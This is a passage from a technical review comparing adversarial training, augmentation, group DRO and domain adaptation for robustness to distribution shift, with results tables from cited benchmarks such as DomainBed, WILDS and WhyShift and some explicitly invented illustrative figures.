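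The Fourier account also fits the results on renditions. Liu and colleagues filtered out high frequencies and measured how much of the spectrum each network needs to classify an image correctly. Adversarially trained networks needed less in every architecture they compared. A cartoon keeps an object's outline but loses its natural texture, so a network that depends less on texture should classify cartoons more accurately. Relying on low frequencies doesn't help with a new viewpoint, because the outline changes too.

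Frequency explains only part of the pattern, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the information in natural images is at low frequencies.

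Hospitals have reason to be cautious about adversarial training. Different exposure settings cause low-frequency changes in an X-ray, altering the brightness and contrast of the whole image. The results on fog and contrast suggest that adversarial training could make a network more sensitive to these changes, although none of the experiments used X-rays.

### Smaller budgets and other distances

These comparisons may be unfair to adversarial training if its perturbation budget was too large. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies used existing robust models without adjusting the budget. Those models came from work on attacks, where a larger budget offers more protection. On corrupted inputs, the loss of standard accuracy from a larger budget can outweigh the benefit.

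ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% with a perturbation budget of 1/255, but lowered it to 73.8% with the common budget of 8/255. The smaller budget needed only a single-step attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.8 points.

Kireev and colleagues also found that the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 16.6% to 10.8%. This matters if doctors use the predicted probability to decide which patients need another scan.

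The gains almost disappeared on the second dataset, ImageNet-100, which has larger images and contains every tenth ImageNet class. Even with the best budget, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to only 47.7% with ∞-norm attacks and 48.4% with 2-norm attacks, which limit the overall size of the change. On CIFAR-10, it still reduced accuracy under fog and contrast corruptions.

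Training with ordinary noise was also more competitive than it first appeared. Networks trained only on noisy images adapted to the exact strength of the noise. Replacing half of each batch with clean images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, above the 83.4% of the best adversarially trained network. Noise training has an advantage on CIFAR-10-C because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise, but it takes little extra compute, so anyone who argues for adversarial training should have to show that it does better.

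Adversarial training can also replace pixel distance with a perceptual distance, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a network. Kireev and colleagues developed a fast approximation of this kind of training. They report that it gives better results on common corruptions than training with pixel distances, and that combining it with augmentation methods such as AugMix improves results further.

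Their reply shows that a budget of 8/255 is a poor choice for corrupted images, and it weakens general conclusions drawn from models trained with large budgets. But common corruptions are synthetic, so the benefit of a small budget on CIFAR-10-C doesn't establish that the same budget would help with new backgrounds or hospitals.

### How adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

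Adversarial training could also do harm when a natural shift breaks a spurious correlation. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove that this can happen in a linear model. The inputs are normally distributed, and the output Y depends only on the core features and noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features in the training data but add no information about Y once the core features are known.

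Let θ be the model's weights and σ² its ordinary mean squared error. For an attack with budget ε in the p-norm, Theorem 1 gives the adversarial loss as

L(θ) = (1 − c²) · σ² + (c · σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and 1/p + 1/q = 1

The proof has three main steps:

1. The attack can change the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, and it can always do so in the direction that increases the error. The worst squared error for one example is therefore (|Y − prediction| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
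2. Multiplying this out gives the squared error, plus 2ε‖θ‖_q times the absolute error, plus ε²‖θ‖_q².
3. The error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is c · σ. Inserting this and rearranging gives the formula.

Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights towards a small q-norm, even if this somewhat increases ordinary error. The q-norm is the length of the weight vector, √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), for 2-norm attacks and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for ∞-norm attacks.

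Suppose the output equals a core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a spurious feature is a near-copy of the core feature, with an added error of standard deviation 0.2. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature and have a squared error of 0.01. The weights (0.5, 0.5) use both and have a squared error of 0.02, so ordinary training prefers the core feature alone. With a budget of 0.5, the adversarial losses are as follows:

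| Attack | q-norm, core only | q-norm, both | Loss, core only | Loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ∞-norm | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ∞-norm, spurious feature at scale 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Under a 2-norm attack, using both features is better because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. An ∞-norm attack can change every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to make the same contribution, and the sum of the weights falls to 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67.

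Putting weight on the spurious feature increases the error sharply when its correlation with the core feature breaks. Suppose the core feature has variance 1, and in the target the spurious feature keeps its variance but becomes independent of the core feature. The squared error of the weights (0.5, 0.5) then rises from 0.02 to 0.52, while that of (1, 0) stays at 0.01.

This also clarifies the earlier argument that adversarial training removes faint cues such as scanner texture. At a scale of 0.1, the near-copy would need a weight of 5, which would bring the sum of the weights to 5.5, so ∞-norm training would avoid it. In this model, adversarial training favours features that are large compared with the budget, whether they are core or spurious, like a lake behind a bird.

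Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which suits backgrounds better than an object's own colour. The theorem also describes the loss with unlimited data, so training on a finite sample may give different results.

### Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks

To test the theory on images, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with two ordinary ones. The 20 were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with 2-norm or ∞-norm attacks, at five attack budgets for each combination of architecture and norm.

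Moayeri and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C corrupts both the object and its background, while ObjectNet shows objects in unusual surroundings and poses. All the networks kept roughly the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller fraction than the others on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on spurious features.

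ARES-Bench's results show a problem with this inference. VGG19's accuracy on ObjectNet is 19% of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 26% for the ordinary ResNet-152 and 18% for the adversarially trained one. VGG19 was not adversarially trained, so a low fraction can simply go with lower standard accuracy. ObjectNet changes viewpoint as well as background.

Tests that change only the background are more convincing. ImageNet-9 groups images into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds, from either the same class or a random one. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten networks trained with 2-norm attacks had a larger gap than the matching ordinary network, as did five of the ten trained with ∞-norm attacks.

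Compared with same-class backgrounds, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the one adversarially trained with the largest 2-norm budget. That budget is extreme, since training with it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. The network trained with the smallest 2-norm budget reached 74.1% on ImageNet.

Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on Waterbirds, then compared accuracy on birds with typical and untypical backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than for ordinary training in all ten networks adversarially trained with 2-norm attacks and in six of the ten trained with ∞-norm attacks. On both datasets, the gap grew almost steadily with the attack budget.

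They also ran the experiment in reverse by adding a spurious colour to CIFAR-10. Images from half the classes usually had a red tint, and images from the other half usually had a green one. Normally trained networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was a more reliable clue to the class, provided the test images kept the tint. The tint shifted a colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times an attack budget of 8/255, so a small attack can't hide it. This supports the idea that a large spurious feature can make a model harder to attack.

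The evidence is fairly strong for 2-norm attacks and mixed for ∞-norm attacks. In further tests on wider ResNets, some networks trained against ∞-norm attacks relied less on the background than the ordinary network did. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this.

### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It studies a linear classifier whose inputs have a core feature, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature, which matches it in a proportion ζ of the training examples. Each feature forms two clusters, and its separability is the squared distance of a cluster's mean from zero, relative to the cluster's variance. Robustness is measured as accuracy on a balanced test set, where the spurious feature does not help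 predict the label.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes as the model does. They therefore train a classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. In this setting, ∞-norm perturbations can improve accuracy on the balanced test under either of two conditions:

- The correlation is only moderate.
- The correlation is strong, but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one.

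If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both ∞-norm and 2-norm perturbations can reduce accuracy.

A rough calculation suggests that this happens because the perturbation moves each feature against the label by the same amount, so a feature with weaker average agreement with the label loses a larger share of its signal. For the spurious feature, average agreement is (2ζ − 1) times the feature's mean, because the examples that contradict the label cancel some of those that match it. The table uses a perturbation of 0.5, much larger than the 0.01 in Wang and colleagues' calculations, to make the effect visible.

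| Core mean | Spurious mean | ζ | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 70% | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 25% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 95% | 33% | 28% |

In the first two rows, the spurious feature loses the larger share, so a classifier trained on the perturbed data should rely on it less. In the last row, the core feature loses more.

Wang and colleagues checked their analysis with simulations, including full adversarial training, and the results matched. But all the simulations used synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so a developer can't yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help on a particular dataset. The study makes it plausible that the mixed results for ∞-norm training reflect real differences between datasets, but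 it doesn't confirm this for deep networks.

### An experiment for current pretrained models

Most of the adversarially trained networks in these studies learned from ImageNet or CIFAR-10 alone, but many developers now start from a model with much broader pre-training. Liu and colleagues started adversarial training from pretrained models, but measured only clean accuracy and resistance to attacks. Starting from ImageNet-21K made little difference to the final result. Starting from CLIP's image network lowered clean accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%, apparently because training largely rebuilt the network's features. A small budget might preserve more of them.

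An experiment to settle the question would vary the perturbation and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose several pretrained models with public training data, so that researchers can check which styles and backgrounds the models have already seen.
2. Fine-tune copies of each model on the same labelled images, with the same computing budget and the same search for good settings. Some copies get ordinary training, some get random noise, and the rest get adversarial training with 2-norm, ∞-norm or perceptual distances.
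3. Include ∞-norm budgets well below 1/255 as well as the usual 4/255, and choose between them on one natural shift that plays no part in the final test.
4. Test changes of style, background, viewpoint and hospital separately, and include objects pasted onto new backgrounds.
5. Compare each adversarially trained copy with the best ordinary copy, and with ordinary copies that have the same standard accuracy because their training stopped earlier.

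Adversarial training would have a real advantage if it beat both kinds of ordinarily trained copy, and training with random noise, on several natural shifts. Gains only on style shifts would match what ARES-Bench found for networks without broad pre-training. If accuracy on new backgrounds fell as the perturbation budget grew, even relative to ordinarily trained copies with the same standard accuracy, the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues describe would apply to pretrained models too.

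## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training when all are tuned equally?

Each specialised method has its own settings, such as the perturbation budget in adversarial training, the strength of augmentation, the weight λ in domain adaptation and the step size in group DRO. To choose these settings, developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on held-out validation data. Under distribution shift, the outcome depends on where the validation data come from. If researchers tune a new method on labelled target data and the other methods on source data, the new method gets information the others lack.

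The choice of tuning data can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods on Terra Incognita, where the target is a new wildlife-camera location. Ordinary training reached 47.2% and group DRO 47.0% when both were tuned on source data, compared with 52.7% and 53.1% when both were tuned on target data. A paper that tuned only group DRO on the target would report a gain of 5.9 points over ordinary training, almost all of it due to the tuning.

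The number of versions tried also affects the comparison. Suppose the versions of a method vary in target accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, and researchers keep the one that does best on the target. On average, the best of 20 versions will be 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of five will be 2.3 above. A method with 20 attempts would therefore beat an identical method with five by about 1.4 points.

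### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets that each contain several domains. It hides one domain as the target and trains on the others. They compared three rules for choosing between versions of a model:

- Source validation holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the version with the highest accuracy on these images.
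- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model several times with the same settings, each time without one of the training domains. It picks the settings that do best on the missing domains, then retrains on all of them.
- Target validation picks the version that does best on labelled images from the target.

Source validation assumes that the target resembles the training domains, while leave-one-domain-out validation assumes only that the target differs from them in much the same way as they differ from one another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call target validation an "oracle" and don't accept it as a fair benchmark. They included it to see how much better the methods could do, and limited each method to 20 evaluations on the target data.

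Source validation can pick the wrong model when the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Suppose a digit's colour matches its class 85% of the time in the source and 15% of the time in the target. A network that uses only colour scores 85% on the validation data and 15% in the target. Source validation would still choose it over a network that uses shape and scores 75% on both. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives this as a likely reason why many methods score lower in DomainBed than in their original papers.

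DomainBed includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same classifier performs best in every training domain. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the seven datasets. Here, DANN and CORAL align the training domains with one another because no target data are available.

| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Target validation |
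|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

The researchers tested each method with 20 random combinations of settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. None of the eight other methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule.

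IRM's small lead under target validation comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, where it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ordinary training. With source validation, both methods scored about 52% on Coloured MNIST. IRM can therefore reduce a network's reliance on colour, but developers needed labelled target data to find the right settings.

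Except on the digit datasets, ordinary training in DomainBed fine-tunes a pre-trained ResNet-50 and augments the images with crops, flips and colour changes. On PACS, it reached 85.7% accuracy, above the best published result of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning, and note that rival methods might also improve with these. DomainBed is therefore evidence against adding a specialised objective to a good baseline, but not against augmentation or pre-training.

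### Ten real-world datasets

DomainBed includes digits and drawings, so specialised methods might do better on shifts from real applications. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested CORAL, IRM and group DRO on ten datasets with such shifts, training only on source data.

They first measured how much the shift hurt performance. Comparing accuracy on source and target data can mislead, because the target data may be harder. In their wheat dataset, for example, some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to detect. Where they had enough data, they therefore trained a reference model on a mixture of source and target data and tested it on the target. For other datasets, their baseline was accuracy on source data or, where the score is for the worst group, average accuracy.

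The table shows six of the ten datasets. The RxRx1 task is to identify which gene researchers altered in a cell, using images from new experimental batches. The Amazon task is to predict a product review's rating, and the score is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

| Dataset and score | Reference | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
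| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Ordinary training had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. The clear exception is CivilComments, where group DRO did better. The groups in that dataset stay the same and only their importance changes, which is the problem group DRO was designed for. CORAL and IRM also improved on ordinary training there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which showed the network more examples from rare groups.

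Poor tuning data can't easily explain these failures, because Koh and colleagues chose settings on a separate validation set with a shift similar to the one in the test set, such as a third group of cameras for iWildCam. CORAL also failed in the later WILDS domain adaptation experiments, even with unlabelled target images. However, the gaps in the table probably overstate the typical harm from distribution shift, because the researchers left out datasets where the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance.

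### No method is best everywhere

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about progress beyond ordinary training. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, four of them synthetic. They created three types of shift by changing how often each value of an attribute, such as an object's colour, occurs in the training data. Their "spurious correlation" is a form of correlation shift, and their "unseen data shift" is a form of diversity shift. Under "low-data drift", some values are rare in the training data but common in the test data, which resembles the changes in group proportions that group DRO addresses.

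Pre-training on ImageNet and augmentation gave large gains in many cases. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was a learned augmentation that uses CycleGAN, a generative network, to change the correlated attribute in an image. Under low-data drift, the most consistent method was pre-training. DANN sometimes helped, but rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation. These results conflict little with DomainBed, because its baseline already included pre-training and augmentation, the two most useful ingredients.

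The averages hide large differences between datasets. Pre-training was the best method for unseen values on the synthetic datasets, but not on iWildCam or Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did best. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. Gao and colleagues got a large gain from varying the stain colour on Camelyon17, but they imitated how stains differ between hospitals instead of changing colours arbitrarily.

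Swapping the task can also change the result. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, every method was perfect at naming the colour of unseen shapes, but the methods were not perfect at naming shapes in new colours. Wiles and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from a dataset alone which method will work best. They recommend starting with augmentations that imitate the expected variation, learning the augmentation if that fails, and using pre-training.

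### Augmentation, adversarial examples and group DRO side by side

None of these three studies includes adversarial examples. Jeon and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They trained more than 100,000 models to test 26 algorithms, including two that generate adversarial examples, ADA and ME-ADA. ADA is the feature-based method of Volpi and colleagues, and ME-ADA is a variant that also favours images for which the network's predictions are uncertain.

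The study uses the same three types of shift as Wiles and colleagues, plus all four ways of combining them. For instance, a dataset can link background colour to shape while leaving out some object colours. Three attributes per dataset give nine single shifts and 24 combinations, so the five "controlled" datasets yield 165 pairs of source and target. iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 add three more. In the controlled targets, every combination of attribute values is equally common.

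The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Scratch" means the network had no pre-training, and "pre-trained" means it was first trained on ImageNet.

| Training | Controlled, scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real, scratch | Real, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
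| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| ADA | 63.0 | 80.2 | 52.9 | 69.7 |
| ME-ADA | 62.4 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Augmentation clearly did best on the controlled datasets, where every method used a ResNet-18. Without pre-training, the three augmentation methods gained 7 to 9 points over ordinary training, while ADA and group DRO gained less than one. Pre-training alone added 19 points. With pre-training, augmentation added another 2 to 4 points, but ADA, ME-ADA and group DRO all did worse than ordinary training.

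On the real datasets, whether the specialised methods beat ordinary training depends on the baseline. Jeon and colleagues name ResNet-18 as their standard network, but on iWildCam most of their methods used about 11,600 MiB of memory, as ResNet-50 did, while ResNet-18 used 3,274 MiB. ResNet-50 is therefore probably the right comparison. With pre-training, AutoAugment scored 2.5 points higher than ResNet-50 and ADA 2.0 points higher, while group DRO scored 3.4 points lower. Compared with ResNet-18, group DRO would appear to gain 2.8 points. Without pre-training, all three augmentation methods were slightly worse than ResNet-50.

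Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation performs best overall on both synthetic and real data. Their results support this strongly for the controlled datasets but only weakly for the real ones, where AutoAugment and ADA differ by 0.6 points with pre-training, less than the reported margins of error of about 1.5. ADA added about 2% to the time per pass through the iWildCam data, compared with 27% for AugMix. ADA's results are some of the better evidence that adversarial examples can help under natural shift, though ADA is not standard adversarial training with a small pixel budget.

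### Results by type of shift

Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three single shifts, followed by unseen values and then rare values. Combined shifts were harder on average, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts grew. But adding rare or unseen values to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further. If a network already relies on colour to recognise shapes, it will probably fail whether or not the backgrounds are new. Jeon and colleagues base these comparisons mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the training sets the same size.

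When networks were trained from scratch, augmentation improved on ordinary training for every shift, whether single or combined. When networks were pre-trained, most methods beat vision-language models such as CLIP and GPT-4o, used without fine-tuning, on rare values, unseen values and the two combined, but most did worse than these models when a spurious correlation was present.

On the three real datasets, the same vision-language models averaged only 24% to 45%. Fine-tuning greatly improved some of them. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam and from 16.3% to 72.7% on FMoW, far above every method in the table, but InstructBLIP reached only 12.1% on iWildCam after fine-tuning. No specialised method was tried on top of these larger models, so it is unknown whether any would improve them further.

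### Were the methods tuned equally well?

Jeon and colleagues gave all methods the same search over learning rates, but list only one value for most method-specific settings. ADA's penalty γ was 1 on every dataset, although Volpi and colleagues had found that the best value depends on the target. Experiments by Sagawa, Idrissi and their colleagues showed that group DRO usually needs strong regularisation and group labels in the validation data. In Jeon and colleagues' controlled tests, the validation data had the same distribution as the training data. Equal tuning may therefore have favoured methods that work well with default settings. Working well with defaults is a real advantage in practice, but these results don't establish what the other methods could achieve.

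The small size of the controlled datasets makes selection even harder. The CelebA dataset for spurious correlation had 227 images, 1% of which went against the correlation. A 15% validation split would contain about 34 images, usually with none of these exceptions. Validation accuracy then can't distinguish a network that relies on hair colour from one that ignores it.

### Does a method that helps with one shift help with others?

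Jeon and colleagues also report that methods that improve robustness to one type of shift tend to help with the others. Earlier studies seem to have found the opposite. Wiles and colleagues found that the best method differed between shifts. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, augmentation helped with renditions but not with French storefronts. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shift rarely carried over to natural shift.

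The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Jeon and colleagues compare raw accuracy, and augmentation raised accuracy even in their tests without shift. Their controlled training sets contained only 49 to 1,600 images, so anything that reduces overfitting should help under every type of shift. Taori and colleagues control for this general improvement by measuring effective robustness.

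The three types of shift also involve the same attributes. Background colour might be linked to the label in one test, unevenly distributed in another and partly missing in a third, so random colour changes could help in all three. By contrast, the tests in *The Many Faces of Robustness* change different things, such as artistic style and the design of shops. Jeon and colleagues' finding is therefore most plausible when the same feature changes in different ways, and it provides little evidence about changes in other features.

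Their own results on real data support this narrower reading. The table shows percentage accuracy with pre-training. L2D learns to change the style of its training images.

| Training | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 66.8 | 49.8 | 86.8 |
| AutoAugment | 70.2 | 50.1 | 90.6 |
| ADA | 70.0 | 50.4 | 88.7 |
| ME-ADA | 65.9 | 51.4 | 81.9 |
| L2D | 64.1 | 45.7 | 94.9 |

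L2D gained 8 points over the baseline on tissue images, where stain colour varies between hospitals, but lost 4 on satellite images (FMoW). ME-ADA did best on FMoW but lost 5 points on tissue images. AutoAugment and ADA improved on the baseline everywhere, though by less than a point on FMoW.

### Correcting spurious correlations with little data

A small medical dataset can make both training and model selection unreliable. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately used small training and validation sets that contained the same very strong spurious correlation. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining on balanced groups with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions.

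The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. CFKD changes an image just enough to flip the network's decision, then adds such images to the training data to weaken the spurious correlation. Adversarial training also searches for a change that misleads the network, but a counterfactual explanation is meant to reveal a feature the network relies on, such as a watermark.

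The result is promising, but Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent team needs to confirm the result. The study applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the spurious correlation, whereas developers typically use it from the start of training.

Every method except CFKD needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tested these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which regions influenced the network's decision. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small.

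They also found that too few examples from small groups made tuning unreliable. Suppose a validation set has 200 images and only four go against the correlation. A network that gets half of all such images right has a 31% chance of getting at least three of these four right. Among ten such networks, about three would appear at least 75% accurate on this group, and the developer might pick one of them.

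### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares all four specialised approaches. In the table, "adaptation" means that a method uses data from the target.

| Study | Adversarial training | Augmentation | DRO | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | No | Mixup, and basic augmentation for most datasets | Group DRO | No |
| Koh and colleagues | No | Not compared | Group DRO | No |
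| Wiles and colleagues | No | Yes | No, but Just Train Twice | Only by updating normalisation statistics |
| Jeon and colleagues | Only ADA and ME-ADA | Yes | Group DRO | No |
| Delzer and Bender | No | Counterfactual images | Group DRO | No |

The missing methods are hard to add mainly because each uses different information, such as target images, group labels or prior knowledge of what will change. A single ranking would partly reflect how much information each method had.

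Researchers could instead run a separate comparison for each level of access to target data. With no target data, they would have to tune every method on source data or a left-out domain. With unlabelled target images, they could include domain adaptation, but they should also allow the images to be used for the other methods. For example, a developer could look at them to design an augmentation. With a few hundred labelled target images, researchers could tune every method on them and also add them to the training set for ordinary training.

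All methods should also get the same amount of computation. Multi-step adversarial training uses more than ordinary training, so ordinary training should get a larger network or more training runs to compensate. All methods should start from the same pre-trained model and use the same basic augmentation. The hyperparameter search should cover the perturbation budget, augmentation strength and group DRO's regularisation as well as the learning rate.

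Finally, the comparison needs many target domains. The Camelyon17 test set contains thousands of images, but they all come from one hospital. More images from that hospital would make the ranking of methods there more precise, but measuring how often the ranking changes between hospitals requires tests at other hospitals.

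## Can the kind of shift be known before a method is chosen?

Augmentation, domain adaptation and group DRO rely on some knowledge of what will change. Developers can choose a perturbation budget for adversarial training without such knowledge, but the changes within that budget may be unrelated to the shift that occurs. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much developers can find out in advance, which depends on whether they have labelled data, unlabelled data or no data from the target.

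### Splitting a drop in performance by cause

With some labelled target data, developers can measure how much of a model's extra loss comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the relation only on inputs that occur in both source and target. They define a shared distribution, whose density is proportional to

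pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

This is high only where both densities are high. Let Rₛ(x) be the model's average loss on input x with source labels and Rₜ(x) its average loss with target labels. With E_c for an average over the shared distribution, the extra loss is

Eₜ[Rₜ] − Eₛ[Rₛ] = (E_c[Rₛ] − Eₛ[Rₛ]) + E_c[Rₜ − Rₛ] + (Eₜ[Rₜ] − E_c[Rₜ])

The first term is large if the target has more of the inputs that were hard in the source. The second measures the effect of changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

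The following figures are invented for illustration:

| Patients | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error, source | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| Infants | 0% | 30% | 0% | unknown | 40% |

Overall error rises from 9% in the source to 23% in the target. On the shared distribution, it is 10% with the source error rates and 15% with the target error rates. The 14-point increase therefore splits into 1 point from harder patients, 5 from the changed relation and 8 from patients unlike those in the source.

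Reweighting the source data could reduce the first part. Cai and colleagues suggest labelling new target data or recording additional variables to address the second part, and collecting examples of the missing kind to address the third. Adversarial training keeps every label fixed, so it doesn't address the 5 points. It could help with the infants only if their X-rays differed from those of older patients in ways that the perturbation budget covers.

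Real inputs rarely fall into a few groups, so the method estimates the terms with a classifier:

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out source data and on labelled target data.
2. Train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal amounts of each or correcting for the difference.
3. Weight each source example by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target example by its probability of coming from the source.
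4. Compute the weighted average losses, which estimate E_c[Rₛ] and E_c[Rₜ].
5. Subtract to get the three terms.

This requires only enough target labels to evaluate a model, not to train one. The split depends on how the shared distribution is defined. If each group's share were proportional to the smaller of its source and target shares, the three parts in the example would be 1.7, 5 and 7.3 points. The third part can also include the effect of a changed relation, because the source has no infants and so nobody can tell whether the relation changed for them.

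Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They deliberately left out education, and a model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. Using the method, they attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. Adding education to the training data, which still came only from West Virginia, raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

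In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the split correctly identified a change in the inputs. Reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the third term was the largest, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The method also helps explain why DANN did no better than ordinary training on satellite images. Cai and colleagues applied the split to each network's internal features instead of the raw images. DANN lost less accuracy than ordinary training from changed features but more from a changed relation between features and labels, a danger that Zhao and colleagues described in theory.

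### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Many methods assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. To find out how often this holds, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets from the American census and traffic records. They looked at 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop mainly to a change in this relation in 80% of the pairs according to its introduction, and in 87.2% according to its detailed results.

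The table shows seven source-target pairs chosen to cover different kinds of shift. The R² values measure how well a straight line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy across 22 methods, with 200 settings per method.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
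| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

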